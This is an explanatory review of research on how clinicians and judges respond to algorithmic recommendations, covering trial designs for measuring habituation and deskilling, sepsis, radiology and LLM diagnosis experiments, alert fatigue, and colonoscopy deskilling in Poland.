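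Users' responsiveness to a tool and the benefit they get from it can change separately. Suppose that new and experienced users both switch to the tool's recommendation in 10% of cases. For every 10 switches, new users gain a net 5 correct decisions, while experienced users choose better when to switch and gain 8. The tool therefore raises accuracy by 5 percentage points for new users and 8 for experienced users, so the habituation effect on accuracy is +3 points although responsiveness hasn't changed. Wang and Baiocchi show how to estimate the gain per switch, provided that seeing a recommendation never makes anyone move away from it.

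### Staggered starts and stops

Wang and Baiocchi propose estimating all four effects by randomly assigning decision makers to start or stop using the tool at different times, with some using it throughout and others never using it. Their name for this, the stepped double wedge design, comes from stepped wedge trials, in which hospitals introduce a treatment one after another. The table shows a version with four periods. The last column is calculated from their formula for the group sizes that minimise the worst-case error across the four effects.

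| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Share of decision makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | No tool | No tool | No tool | No tool | 17.8% |
| Always | Tool | Tool | Tool | Tool | 14.9% |
| Start in 2 | No tool | Tool | Tool | Tool | 12.0% |
| Start in 3 | No tool | No tool | Tool | Tool | 12.7% |
| Start in 4 | No tool | No tool | No tool | Tool | 14.5% |
| Stop in 2 | Tool | No tool | No tool | No tool | 8.5% |
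| Stop in 3 | Tool | Tool | No tool | No tool | 9.1% |
| Stop in 4 | Tool | Tool | Tool | No tool | 10.5% |

In period 3, the "always" and "stop in 4" groups have used the tool from the beginning, while the "never" and "start in 4" groups have not used it. The global effect is the difference between these two sets. Comparing the "start in 3" group with people who have not used the tool gives the immediate effect, and comparing it with people who have always used it gives the habituation effect. The skilling effect is the difference between the "stop in 3" group and people who have not used the tool. The "never" group is the largest because three of the four comparisons use it.

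The design could also help to show whether habit depends on the share of patients for whom a doctor has seen recommendations or on the number of recommendations she has seen. A doctor who starts using the tool after 100 patients and then uses it for another 100 has seen recommendations for half of her patients. With a baseline of 0.3 and a slope of 0.5, the exposure formula gives her a responsiveness of 0.55. It gives 0.8 for a doctor who has used the tool for all of her first 100 patients. If habit depends on the number of recommendations, the two should respond about equally, apart from any effect of the first doctor's longer practice.

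This design is harder to run than a case-randomised trial. Dane County's court staff needed only the last digit of the case number to assign each case, but a hospital would need a schedule for each doctor and software that tracks her place in it. The algorithm must also stay the same throughout. Doctors may tell colleagues what they think of the tool, or compete for the same intensive-care beds. Researchers might then have to randomise whole hospitals, which would leave fewer units to compare.

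### An example with growing agreement

Wang and Baiocchi calculate how far off a case-randomised trial's estimate of the global effect would be if people came to agree with a tool more and more. In their model, seeing a recommendation raises agreement by a fixed initial amount, plus a further amount that depends on recent exposure, measured from 0 to 1. If recent exposure moves halfway towards 1 after each treated case and halfway towards 0 after each untreated one, three treated cases in a row raise it from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875.

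Suppose also that a doctor's decisions match 60% of the tool's recommendations when she doesn't see them. Seeing a recommendation raises that rate by 10 percentage points, and recent exposure can raise it by up to 20 more. The tool is right in 80% of cases. Each decision is yes or no, so the doctor is correct if she agrees with a right recommendation or disagrees with a wrong one.

| Doctor's situation | Agreement | Correct decisions | Switch rate |
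|---|---|---|---|
| Never sees recommendations | 60% | 56% | |
| Sees one for the first time | 70% | 62% | 0.25 |
| Has long seen one in every case | 90% | 74% | 0.75 |
| Has long seen one in a random half of cases, and sees one now | 80% | 68% | 0.50 |

The true global effect after long use is 74 − 56 = 18 percentage points, but a long case-randomised trial gives 68 − 56 = 12. The 6-point shortfall is the product of the share of untreated cases (0.5), twice the tool's accuracy minus one (0.6), and the extra agreement that exposure can add (0.2). The trial's switch rate of 0.5 is halfway between the first reaction and the response after long exposure, so it does not measure either one.

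The size of this error depends on the model's crude assumption that a doctor is as likely to agree with a wrong recommendation as with a right one. This assumption is why she is correct only 56% of the time on her own. A real doctor has other information about the patient, so she would agree more often with the right recommendations. Wang and Baiocchi call the growing agreement "automation bias", although the doctor in their model has no other information to disregard.

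They also model a doctor who becomes less inclined to agree with the tool because of its errors. In that case, a long case-randomised trial with the same figures overstates the global effect by 1.2 points. If she instead learns to accept correct recommendations and reject wrong ones, the trial understates the effect by 10 points.

### How many decision makers a trial needs

The large advantage of randomising cases is that each doctor decides both with and without the tool, so differences between doctors largely cancel out. In the staggered design, researchers compare different doctors at each point in time, so they need many more doctors. Wang and Baiocchi simulated both designs and compared their total error, which combines bias with chance variation. Adding decision makers reduces chance variation but doesn't remove the bias of the case-randomised trial, so with enough decision makers the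 staggered design gives the better estimate of the global effect. The table shows roughly how many are needed.

| Greatest change in agreement from exposure | Growing agreement | Alert fatigue | Learning which advice to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 3,678 | Not reached | 1,247 |
| 10 points | 833 | Not reached | 260 |
| 20 points | 175 | 5,827 | Better at every size simulated |

For alert fatigue, the first column shows how much agreement would fall if every recent recommendation had been wrong. The actual fall is much smaller with a fairly accurate tool, so there is little bias to remove. All these numbers depend on the simulation's settings, such as how much doctors differ from one another.

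Most trials are far smaller. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, from papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. The median trial had 89 decision makers, each of whom made about 28 decisions. Trials that randomised individual decisions had a median of 27.5 people. With 89 people in the four-period design above, researchers would estimate the skilling effect in the last period by comparing about 9 people who had just lost the tool with 16 who had never used it. Even a small staggered trial has some value, because a case-randomised trial can't separate the immediate, habituation and skilling effects without assumptions about how behaviour changes.

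Of the 274 trials, 149 were in medicine, and 75.2% took place in a laboratory or used written case descriptions. Although every trial included people who used the tool more than once, only 51 (18.6%) examined whether its effect changed with repeated exposure or persisted after its removal. That figure is approximate because an AI research tool searched for and classified the papers, and a single human reviewer then corrected its classification of repeated exposure in 36 cases.

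In 124 of the other trials, researchers assigned each person to work either always with the tool or always without it, so these trials could still provide some evidence. The difference between the two groups in the first case is the tool's immediate effect, and in later cases it also includes habituation. A change in this difference between early and late cases therefore measures habituation if the tool's effect on a newcomer would have stayed the same. That assumption is more plausible over an hour in a laboratory than over a year in a hospital.

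Another 65 trials used a crossover design, in which one group starts with the tool and the other without it, and they swap halfway. In the earlier hospital example, suppose that in the first half 80% of diagnoses are correct with the tool and 70% without it, a benefit of 10 points. In the second half, the new users also get 80% right, but the people who have just lost the tool get only 66%. The apparent benefit rises to 14 points because the comparison group has become worse. Researchers could detect this loss of skill by comparing the two halves, but would miss it if they only reported the average benefit of 12 points.

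## Do clinicians change their decisions when they see a recommendation?

Clinicians do change some of their decisions after seeing a recommendation, both in experiments with written cases and in working hospitals. How many they change depends on how following the advice is defined. Doctors who respond more to recommendations do not always make better decisions. Most of the experiments last between twenty minutes and a few hours, so they measure roughly how clinicians first react.

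### An experiment on sepsis treatment

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which blood pressure can fall so low that organs fail. Doctors raise the pressure with intravenous fluids or vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too much fluid can fill the lungs, so the right balance is hard to judge in patients with other conditions, such as heart disease. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) examines how doctors use an algorithm's advice on such patients. The algorithm finds the 100 most similar patients in a hospital database, groups them by the treatment they received and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate.

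The researchers first estimated how well the algorithm would have done for 6,928 past patients. Overall, its recommendations looked better than the decisions of the patients' own doctors. The advantage disappeared for patients with abnormal results in many organ systems and for those whose plausible treatments differed widely, who are the patients doctors are most likely to want help with.

In the experiment, 228 American critical care physicians each decided on four to six written cases, which the researchers based on real patients and chose for their complexity. For each case, the physician picked one of 14 to 16 treatments. Each physician saw the algorithm's advice in all but one randomly selected case. The researchers also randomly assigned each physician to one format of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Five sepsis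 specialists had scored all the treatments beforehand without seeing the algorithm's output. A decision counted as optimal if the chosen treatment had the highest score for that case.

The switch rates in the table follow from the published percentages. For options to avoid, agreement means choosing none of them.

| Format of advice | Agreement without advice | Agreement with advice | Switch rate | Optimal decisions with advice | Optimal if physicians had always followed it |
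|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 8.0% | 26.8% | 0.20 | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 15.6% | 38.5% | 0.27 | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 89.8% | 95.4% | 0.55 | 42.9% | 43.2% |

When shown a single recommended treatment, physicians adopted it in about a fifth of the cases where they would otherwise have chosen something else. This responsiveness is close to the 0.19 for the judge in Dane County, although the judge had two options and the physicians had about fifteen. Switches away from the recommendation could also distort this estimate less than the judge's, because only 8% of the physicians' unaided decisions matched the recommendation. Even if physicians had switched away in all of those cases, the true responsiveness would be no higher than 0.29.

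The rate of 0.55 for options to avoid rests on few cases, because physicians rarely chose those treatments anyway (about 23 of 225 unaided decisions). It is also easy to comply with a warning when a dozen other treatments remain. The rate therefore does not mean that warnings are more persuasive. Some of the compliance did harm, since the share of physicians choosing a good treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1% when the algorithm warned against it.

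Sivaraman and colleagues found no significant difference between good and poor advice in how strongly a single recommendation drew physicians to the named treatment. This suggests that physicians could not tell which recommendations to follow, although the test compared odds, which can give a different impression from switch rates. Among physicians who saw options to consider, agreement rose from 29.7% to 57.2% when the advice was good and from 1.8% to 17.8% when it was poor. The odds of agreement rose more for poor advice, but the switch rate was higher for good advice (0.39 against 0.16). The study used only six cases, too few for either comparison to establish how well physicians tell good advice from poor.

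Unaided physicians made the optimal decision 47.1% of the time. Physicians shown a single recommended treatment did so 56.3% of the time, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.077). The other two formats made no significant difference either. There is stronger evidence that a single recommendation led to better decisions than options to avoid (p = 0.002). The researchers had expected less prescriptive advice to protect physicians from the algorithm's mistakes.

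The gap between 56.3% and 31.8% shows that physicians did not follow the algorithm blindly. Whether the advice helped them depends on the comparison with 47.1%, because a physician who ignored every recommendation would also have beaten 31.8%.

### Moving part of the way

Physicians could also change their plans considerably in response to a recommendation without choosing the recommended treatment. The treatments form a grid, with the amount of fluid along one side and the use of vasopressors along the other. Suppose a physician plans to give more than a litre of fluid and several vasopressors, but the algorithm recommends up to a litre and no vasopressor. After seeing the recommendation, she decides to give up to a litre of fluid and one vasopressor.

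Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation". They counted a treatment as adjacent if it matched the recommendation on one axis of the grid and was one step away on the other. The share of physicians choosing an adjacent treatment fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when the single recommendation was good, and rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when it was poor. The rise alone could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but the difference between the two shifts is unlikely to be. Across all cases the shifts cancelled out, and the share stayed at 33%.

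Raji and Liu's decision rule cannot represent this behaviour because it allows only two results, the default decision or the recommendation. Under that rule, the physician with one vasopressor would count as having ignored the advice. In one case, a previously healthy 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection, the recommendation raised the share of physicians choosing a conditional plan by 24 percentage points. Such a plan might be to give some fluid and start a vasopressor only if the fluid didn't work. The algorithm could not have recommended a conditional plan because its options didn't include any.

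Studies of exposure to recommendations can miss some of their influence if they record only exact agreement. If physicians copied a new tool's recommendations at first and later learned to adapt them, their measured switch rate would fall even though the tool still influenced them just as often.

The physicians' written comments may explain why they adapted the advice. Seven wrote that it had made them think harder about the patient, and five of those seven had seen a single recommendation. One felt "like someone else was watching over me judging my decision", which also fits McLaughlin and Spiess's account of a penalty for overruling a recommendation. Physicians who saw several options complained of confusion more often, and the researchers suggest that working out what the options meant distracted them from the patient.

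The evidence for adaptation is weaker than the evidence for the shift towards the named treatment. To explain the main result, the researchers added this analysis after collecting the data. When the advice was poor, physicians who chose adjacent treatments were far more likely to be right than those who chose more distant ones. But that depends on where the specialists' preferred treatments lay on the grid, which in these cases tended to be close to the algorithm's choice. If the algorithm had been further off, moving part of the way towards it could have made decisions worse. An experiment that varied how far the recommendations were from the best treatment would show whether physicians recognise poor advice or simply compromise with it.

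### How radiologists weigh a prediction

It is easier to see when people move partway toward a recommendation if they report probabilities. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to judge chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists estimated the probability of each possible condition and said whether they would recommend treatment or further tests. In some cases they saw the probability that an algorithm had calculated from the X-ray, and in some they also saw the patient's clinical history, which the algorithm did not use. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five chest radiology specialists.

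Seeing the algorithm's prediction reduced the average gap between its probability estimate and the radiologist's by 18.3%, which is comparable to a switch rate of 0.18. This average doesn't show whether every radiologist moved about a fifth of the way toward the algorithm's estimate or a few copied it outright.

Radiologists' accuracy did not improve on average when they saw the algorithm's prediction, even though the algorithm was more accurate than 78% of them. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. Combining the algorithm's prediction with what radiologists know should therefore have produced better diagnoses than either alone.

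To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who combines evidence correctly. Such a person starts with the odds of disease based on her own reading and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which expresses how much more probable the algorithm's output is if the disease is present than if it is absent. On a logarithmic scale the multiplication becomes a sum, and each part can have a weight:

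log(final odds) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio) + *d* × log(own odds)

Correct reasoning requires a weight of 1 on both the algorithm's output and the radiologist's own reading. The best-fitting model gave *b* = 0.26 for the algorithm and *d* = 0.88 for the radiologist's reading. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of disease at 20% (odds of 1 to 4), and the algorithm's output has a likelihood ratio of 6. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds should become 6 to 4, a probability of 60%. With the estimated weights, she would report 32%.

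But the radiologist and the algorithm look at the same X-ray, so their evidence is not independent. In the best-fitting model, radiologists overlook this. Suppose a condition appears in 10% of X-rays, a radiologist puts its probability in one patient at 50%, and the algorithm's prediction is 30%. If she overlooks the overlap, she takes 30% as a sign of disease because it is well above 10%, and with the estimated weights she raises her probability to 59%. Yet the algorithm's prediction may be based on the same shadow she has already seen, in which case it adds little, and a prediction of only 30% might even be a reason to doubt that the patient has the condition.

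The radiologists behaved much like this. When the algorithm's probability was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised their own estimates on average, whereas correct reasoning would have lowered them. Seeing the prediction made them less accurate in these uncertain cases and more accurate when the algorithm was confident that a condition was absent, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. In the models of costly attention, advice about a yes-or-no question never does harm on average, but those models assume that people combine evidence correctly. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should give most cases either to the algorithm or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction, unless training can correct these mistakes.

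The researchers estimated the weights with a statistical model they had not specified in advance, but the pattern of gains and losses doesn't depend on that model because it comes directly from comparing cases with and without the prediction.

The experiment also provides some evidence about whether earlier exposure to the algorithm changes how radiologists respond to it. The algorithm's effects in the first block of cases did not differ detectably from its effects overall. In one version, 33 radiologists judged the same patients again after at least two weeks. Having seen a patient's prediction in an earlier session no longer moved their answers closer to that prediction. Memory of individual predictions therefore seems to fade, though radiologists could still have learned something general about the algorithm. No participant was completely new to it, because the researchers showed everyone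 fifty example predictions before the experiment began. About 60% had already worked with AI tools for radiology.

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed 140 radiologists from the same project and a wider set of 15 conditions. They measured error as the gap between a radiologist's probability and the specialists', on a scale of 0 to 100. Radiologists' average unaided errors ranged from 6 to 14 points. The algorithm's effect ranged from increasing a radiologist's error by 1.3 points to reducing it by 1.4, although these extremes partly reflect chance.

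Years of practice, specialist training in chest radiology and previous experience with AI tools did not predict which radiologists would benefit. Experience with AI tools is a crude measure of exposure, however, and radiologists who have it may differ in other ways from those who do not. Such experience could also change how much radiologists respond to recommendations without changing how much they benefit. Less accurate radiologists did not reliably gain more either. They appear to in a simple comparison, but only because someone who happens to do badly on a few unaided cases will usually do better on the same cases the next time. The pattern disappeared when Yu and colleagues measured skill and benefit on separate sets of cases.

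The algorithm's accuracy mattered much more. When its probability was within 20 points of the specialists', seeing it reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points. In the rare cases where it was off by more than 80 points, seeing it increased their error by 17 points. Because of the study's design, the researchers could not check whether radiologists learned to use the predictions better as they saw more cases.

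### What happens when researchers plant errors

Algorithms tend to make mistakes in difficult cases, where a clinician might have gone wrong anyway. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians reached the right diagnosis in 62.5% of cases when the software's suggestion was correct and in 40.0% when it was wrong. If the wrong suggestions were for harder cases, some of this gap would have existed without the software. Researchers can avoid this problem by altering the advice in cases they choose.

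Qazi and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to work through six written cases, with ChatGPT's recommendations available. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included training in how to evaluate a language model's answers critically. For half of them, the researchers inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's recommendations in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of the physicians did so.

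Physicians who received unaltered recommendations named the correct diagnosis as their first choice in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who received some flawed ones. The gap was 14.4 percentage points, or 18.3 after statistical adjustment. These averages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well in those three, the unadjusted gap in the cases with flawed advice was about 29 points, and the accuracy of physicians who received that advice was about 62%.

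The recommendations influenced the physicians, but the trial doesn't show how much the errors lowered accuracy compared with no advice, because the comparison group received correct advice. If physicians working alone would have diagnosed 75% of these cases correctly, about 15 points of the 29-point difference between the groups would be the benefit of good advice and about 13 the harm of bad advice. A third group without ChatGPT would have let the researchers measure the two effects separately and calculate a switch rate for each.

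Other experiments also suggest that planted errors mislead clinicians. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes experiments in which clinicians read X-rays and mammograms much less accurately when the software was wrong or missed a cancer. The review treats these results as preliminary because they come from single studies or simulated reading sessions.

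*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a later attempt to make physicians more selective about which recommendations they follow. All 72 physicians in the trial had AI training and could consult ChatGPT on six cases, and its recommendations contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating from three other language models, shown with a traffic-light colour. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

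The two groups received the same recommendations, so the extra information must have changed how physicians used them. The result doesn't show which of the two cues caused the change, or whether physicians rejected more of the incorrect recommendations or accepted more of the correct ones.

Another remedy is to hide predictions that are likely to be wrong, as McLaughlin and Spiess suggested for a different reason. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm but led to more missed cases. Clinicians may take the absence of a warning as a sign that the patient is well, so hiding a recommendation could still influence their decisions.

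### When the language model is right

Physicians may also fail to use good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians worked through written cases using their usual resources, either with or without GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 made no significant difference to their scores. According to Sánchez, the physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

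A trial in Pakistan had a very different result. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* tested GPT-4o with physicians who had first been trained in AI. LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers ran the trial, reports that the 58 participants averaged 71% with GPT-4o and 43% without it. Training may explain part of the contrast with the American trial, since physicians who don't know how to prompt a language model may never get its best answer. But the physicians in Pakistan scored much lower without AI than those in the American trial, which left them more room to improve, and they used a newer model.

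Neither trial reports how often physicians changed their decisions after seeing a recommendation. A language model makes a recommendation only when someone asks for one, and its answer depends on the question. To estimate how often physicians switched, researchers would need to know what each physician asked, what the model replied and what the physician would have decided without it. An overall score can stay the same because physicians never consulted the model, because they rejected its advice, or because they adopted good and bad suggestions equally often.

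### Evidence from routine care

In a written case, a mistake harms nobody and the clinician has no other patients waiting. Trials in real clinics are more realistic, but they often measure individual decisions less precisely.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) found no sign that specialists changed their decisions when they received a chatbot's report before a consultation. The researchers used a statistical classifier to predict from the physicians' notes which physicians had received a report, and its predictions were little better than chance. The notes also showed no significant differences in the tests ordered, the diagnoses or the treatment plans. The researchers took this as strong evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. It is weaker evidence that the reports had no influence, because changes in opposite directions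 could have cancelled out, as they nearly did in Dane County.

Trials of image-reading software have found clearer changes. Sánchez describes two colonoscopy trials in which software marked possible growths on the screen as the doctor examined the bowel. In one trial, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. In the other, the rates were 29.1% and 20.3%. In the Swedish MASAI trial of 105,934 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening by two readers. In an earlier analysis of about 80,000 of these women, radiologists called back 2.2% for further tests with AI support and 2.0% without it.

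These figures describe what doctors found and did, and there is less evidence about patients' health. Neither colonoscopy trial measured how many people later developed bowel cancer. MASAI counted the breast cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The new system was no worse by this measure, but the difference could be due to chance. The AI-supported system also reduced the number of readings by 44%, so MASAI tested more than how radiologists respond to advice.

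The INSPIRE trials tested prompts about antibiotics by randomising whole community hospitals in the United States, rather than patients or individual clinicians as in the trials described so far. Doctors often give newly admitted patients an extended-spectrum antibiotic, which also works against some drug-resistant bacteria, although most patients don't need it. When a doctor ordered one, software estimated the patient's risk of a resistant infection. If the estimate was below 10%, a prompt recommended a standard antibiotic instead.

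In *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia*, Gohil and colleagues (2024) assigned 29 hospitals to use the prompts, together with staff education and feedback, and 30 to continue their usual efforts to limit antibiotics. Over 15 months, the prompts and accompanying measures reduced the use of extended-spectrum antibiotics in the first three days of a hospital stay by 28%. A parallel trial on urinary tract infections found a 17% reduction. Patients with pneumonia did not stay in hospital significantly longer, and the time before any transfer to intensive care did not differ significantly. Clinicians' decisions changed a great deal without apparent harm to patients, which is a success for a tool meant to slow the spread of resistance, because its benefits go mainly to future patients.

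A prompt appeared only after a doctor had ordered something other than the standard antibiotic, so every prompt contradicted the doctor's order. The switch rate is therefore the share of prompted orders that doctors changed. The 28% reduction is in days of treatment, includes high-risk patients for whom no prompt appeared, and may be partly due to education and feedback, so it does not estimate the switch rate. Doctors may also have learned from earlier prompts to order the standard antibiotic straight away. The comparison between hospitals includes any such learning, which the switch rate would miss.

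GOLDEN BRIDGE II, published in the BMJ in 2026, tested an AI system for stroke care in 77 Chinese hospitals with about 21,600 patients. The system analyses brain scans, suggests what caused the stroke and recommends treatment to prevent another. In the hospitals that used it, the rate of new strokes, heart attacks and other serious vascular events within three months was about a quarter lower. Few trials of decision aids have shown a change in patients' health. But the lower rate doesn't show which prescriptions doctors changed or how often they would have chosen the same drugs without the system, so it can't be used to estimate how much they responded to the recommendations.

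## Does long use change how clinicians decide, with and without the tool?

Clinicians who receive many reminders accept a smaller share of them, but there is little evidence that they stop responding just because time passes. The evidence on their unaided decisions comes mostly from colonoscopy. After doctors in Poland started using AI, they found growths in fewer patients when they worked without it, while doctors in Japan and Norway showed no such decline. None of these studies compared long-time users with similar clinicians who had never used the tool, so they did not measure the habituation or skilling effect as Wang and Baiocchi define it.

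### Too many reminders or too much time

Clinicians override between half and nearly all of the alerts they receive, and hospitals usually blame alert fatigue. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for this fatigue. The first is overload: a clinician gets more alerts than she has time to sort through, many of them useless. If so, how often she responds should depend on how many alerts she gets at once and how often they repeat. The second is desensitisation: she gradually stops noticing an alert she has seen many times. If so, she should respond most often just after the alert is introduced and less often over time.

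The researchers used the records of 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York, from January 2010 to June 2013. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as a vaccination or a cancer screening, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the warnings.

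Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, and each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate (95% confidence interval 18% to 40%). About a quarter of the typical clinician's reminders repeated one she had already seen for the same patient that year. Each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats was associated with a 10% lower acceptance rate. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

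Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitisation by following six new reminders for at least six months each. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one, a reminder about flu vaccination for patients over 65. It probably declined because patients who came late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly fell, and the remaining three had no clear pattern.

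These results fit overload better than desensitisation, because acceptance varied with the number of reminders per visit and not with the age of the reminder. But the 30% figure comes from comparing different clinicians' averages, so it doesn't show that the same clinician accepts fewer reminders when she gets more of them. Ignoring reminders could also cause clinicians to get more of them, since an ignored reminder may well appear again at the patient's next visit.

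The figure could also arise if clinicians act on the same number of reminders however many they get. The median was about three reminders per visit. A clinician who has time for only one per visit accepts a third of them when she gets three and a quarter when she gets four. That is a 25% drop in her acceptance rate, well within the estimate's margin of error. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders, which suggests that overload was not the cause. Their patients may have taken more medicines and needed more care.

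The test for desensitisation has a different weakness, because most of any decline in clinicians' response to reminders in general could have happened years before the study began. The six reminders were new, but the health centres had used the same record system since 2003, and the typical clinician received over 4,000 reminders a year. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with alerts that asked doctors to refer patients to a clinical trial. The response to those alerts fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. That looks like desensitisation, but it could also have happened because doctors referred the most suitable patients first.

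The New York results are partly consistent with Raji and Liu's capacity formula, in which the share of flagged cases matters and the total number of patients does not. The effect of repetition fits their trust formula at least as well, because a clinician who keeps seeing the same reminder for the same patient has reason to expect the next one to be useless too.

### Clinics where the response did not decline

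Five university-affiliated family medicine clinics in the American Midwest had the opposite experience with a reminder system they introduced in 2006. Over six and a half years, clinicians received 988,149 reminders and acted on 60% of them. The odds of action rose by a factor of 1.18 with each additional reminder at the same visit and by a factor of 1.01 with each month, which compounds to roughly a doubling over 78 months. The increase came while the clinics were phasing in the system, and the response then levelled off.

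Doctors at the Midwestern clinics helped choose the reminders, and a reminder appeared only when a service was due. It was usually a short line on a paper form that the clinician could deal with at any point in the visit. In New York, reminders usually appeared on the screen when the clinician opened the patient's record. The Midwestern clinicians could also earn a small bonus of about $12 per half-day session if they regularly returned the forms with at least one entry.

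The two places also counted responses differently. In the Midwest, "action" included noting that the patient had declined the service or did not need it. In New York, a clinician had to click "accept" or open the suggested set of orders. A clinician who answered every reminder by recording that the patient had declined would have scored 100% in the Midwest and might have scored zero in New York. The Midwestern figures therefore show that clinicians can keep dealing with reminders for years, but not that they remain equally willing to change their decisions.

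### Measuring alert fatigue

This confusion is common in the literature. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts to clinicians and found that only one included a way to tell whether alert fatigue was present. That review used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. The others most often reported the number of alerts and how often clinicians accepted or overrode them. Only three of the 22 reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

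Override rates can change without any change in behaviour. Ancker and colleagues mention a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. Before the change, the pharmacists accepted 7 of every 100 alerts. If the hospital had removed 50 that they always overrode, they would have accepted the same 7 of the remaining 50, an override rate of 86%.

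Ray and colleagues propose using the term "alert fatigue" only when appropriate responses fall substantially and lastingly below an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. The 30% figure from New York does not meet this standard. It comes from comparing different clinicians, and it counts every acceptance as a success whether or not the patient needed the service. Ray and colleagues also argue that fatigue is a more convincing explanation when clinicians override all kinds of alert at similar rates. The New York clinicians accepted about a fifth of the reminders but fewer than 1% of the drug warnings, which looks more like a judgment about which alerts are worth reading than like fatigue.

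A falling acceptance rate can even mean that reminders have worked. If a doctor learns to offer the flu vaccine before the reminder appears, the reminders she still receives will mostly concern patients who have refused it. She will then accept a smaller share of them than she did at first, although more of her patients are vaccinated. To tell such learning from fatigue, researchers would have to hide some reminders at random and see what clinicians do without them.

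Sepsis software would be a good place to look for fatigue caused by inaccuracy. Sánchez reports that a sepsis model already in hospital use had an area under the curve of only 0.63 in an external test. This means that, given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model scores the patient with sepsis higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Doctors have good reason to discount such a model. Its accuracy doesn't show whether they do, or after how many false alarms. Finding that out would require records of each doctor's responses from the first alert onwards.

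### Colonoscopy in Poland

Colonoscopy allows a more direct test of what happens to unaided decisions, because the software can be switched off. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced detection software at the end of 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The software was then automatically on or off depending on the date. The study compared examinations from about three months before and three months after the software was introduced, excluding the first 100 at each centre after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each performed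 more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years of experience.

| Period | Software | Examinations | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | Not available | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After introduction | Off | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| After introduction | On | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

Adenoma detection without the software fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed this result. The researchers concluded that continuous exposure to AI might make doctors worse at finding adenomas on their own.

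The examinations with the software on make this conclusion less certain. In earlier trials, such software had raised detection by about 8 points. If the Polish doctors had only become dependent on it, switching it on should have restored detection to at least its old level. But detection with the software on was 3 points lower than before the software was introduced, though this difference could be due to chance. Either the doctors had lost more skill than the software could make up for, or something else, such as a change in the patients, had lowered detection on all days.

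The mix of patients changed between the two periods. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists who needed an examination for other reasons. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, and the later patients were slightly younger and more often men. The researchers could adjust for sex and age, though they only divided age into under 60 and 60 or over. They could not adjust well for the reason for the examination, which was unknown for 37% of patients. The earlier period was also mostly in autumn and the later one in winter. Data from the same months of the previous year would show whether detection usually drops at that time.

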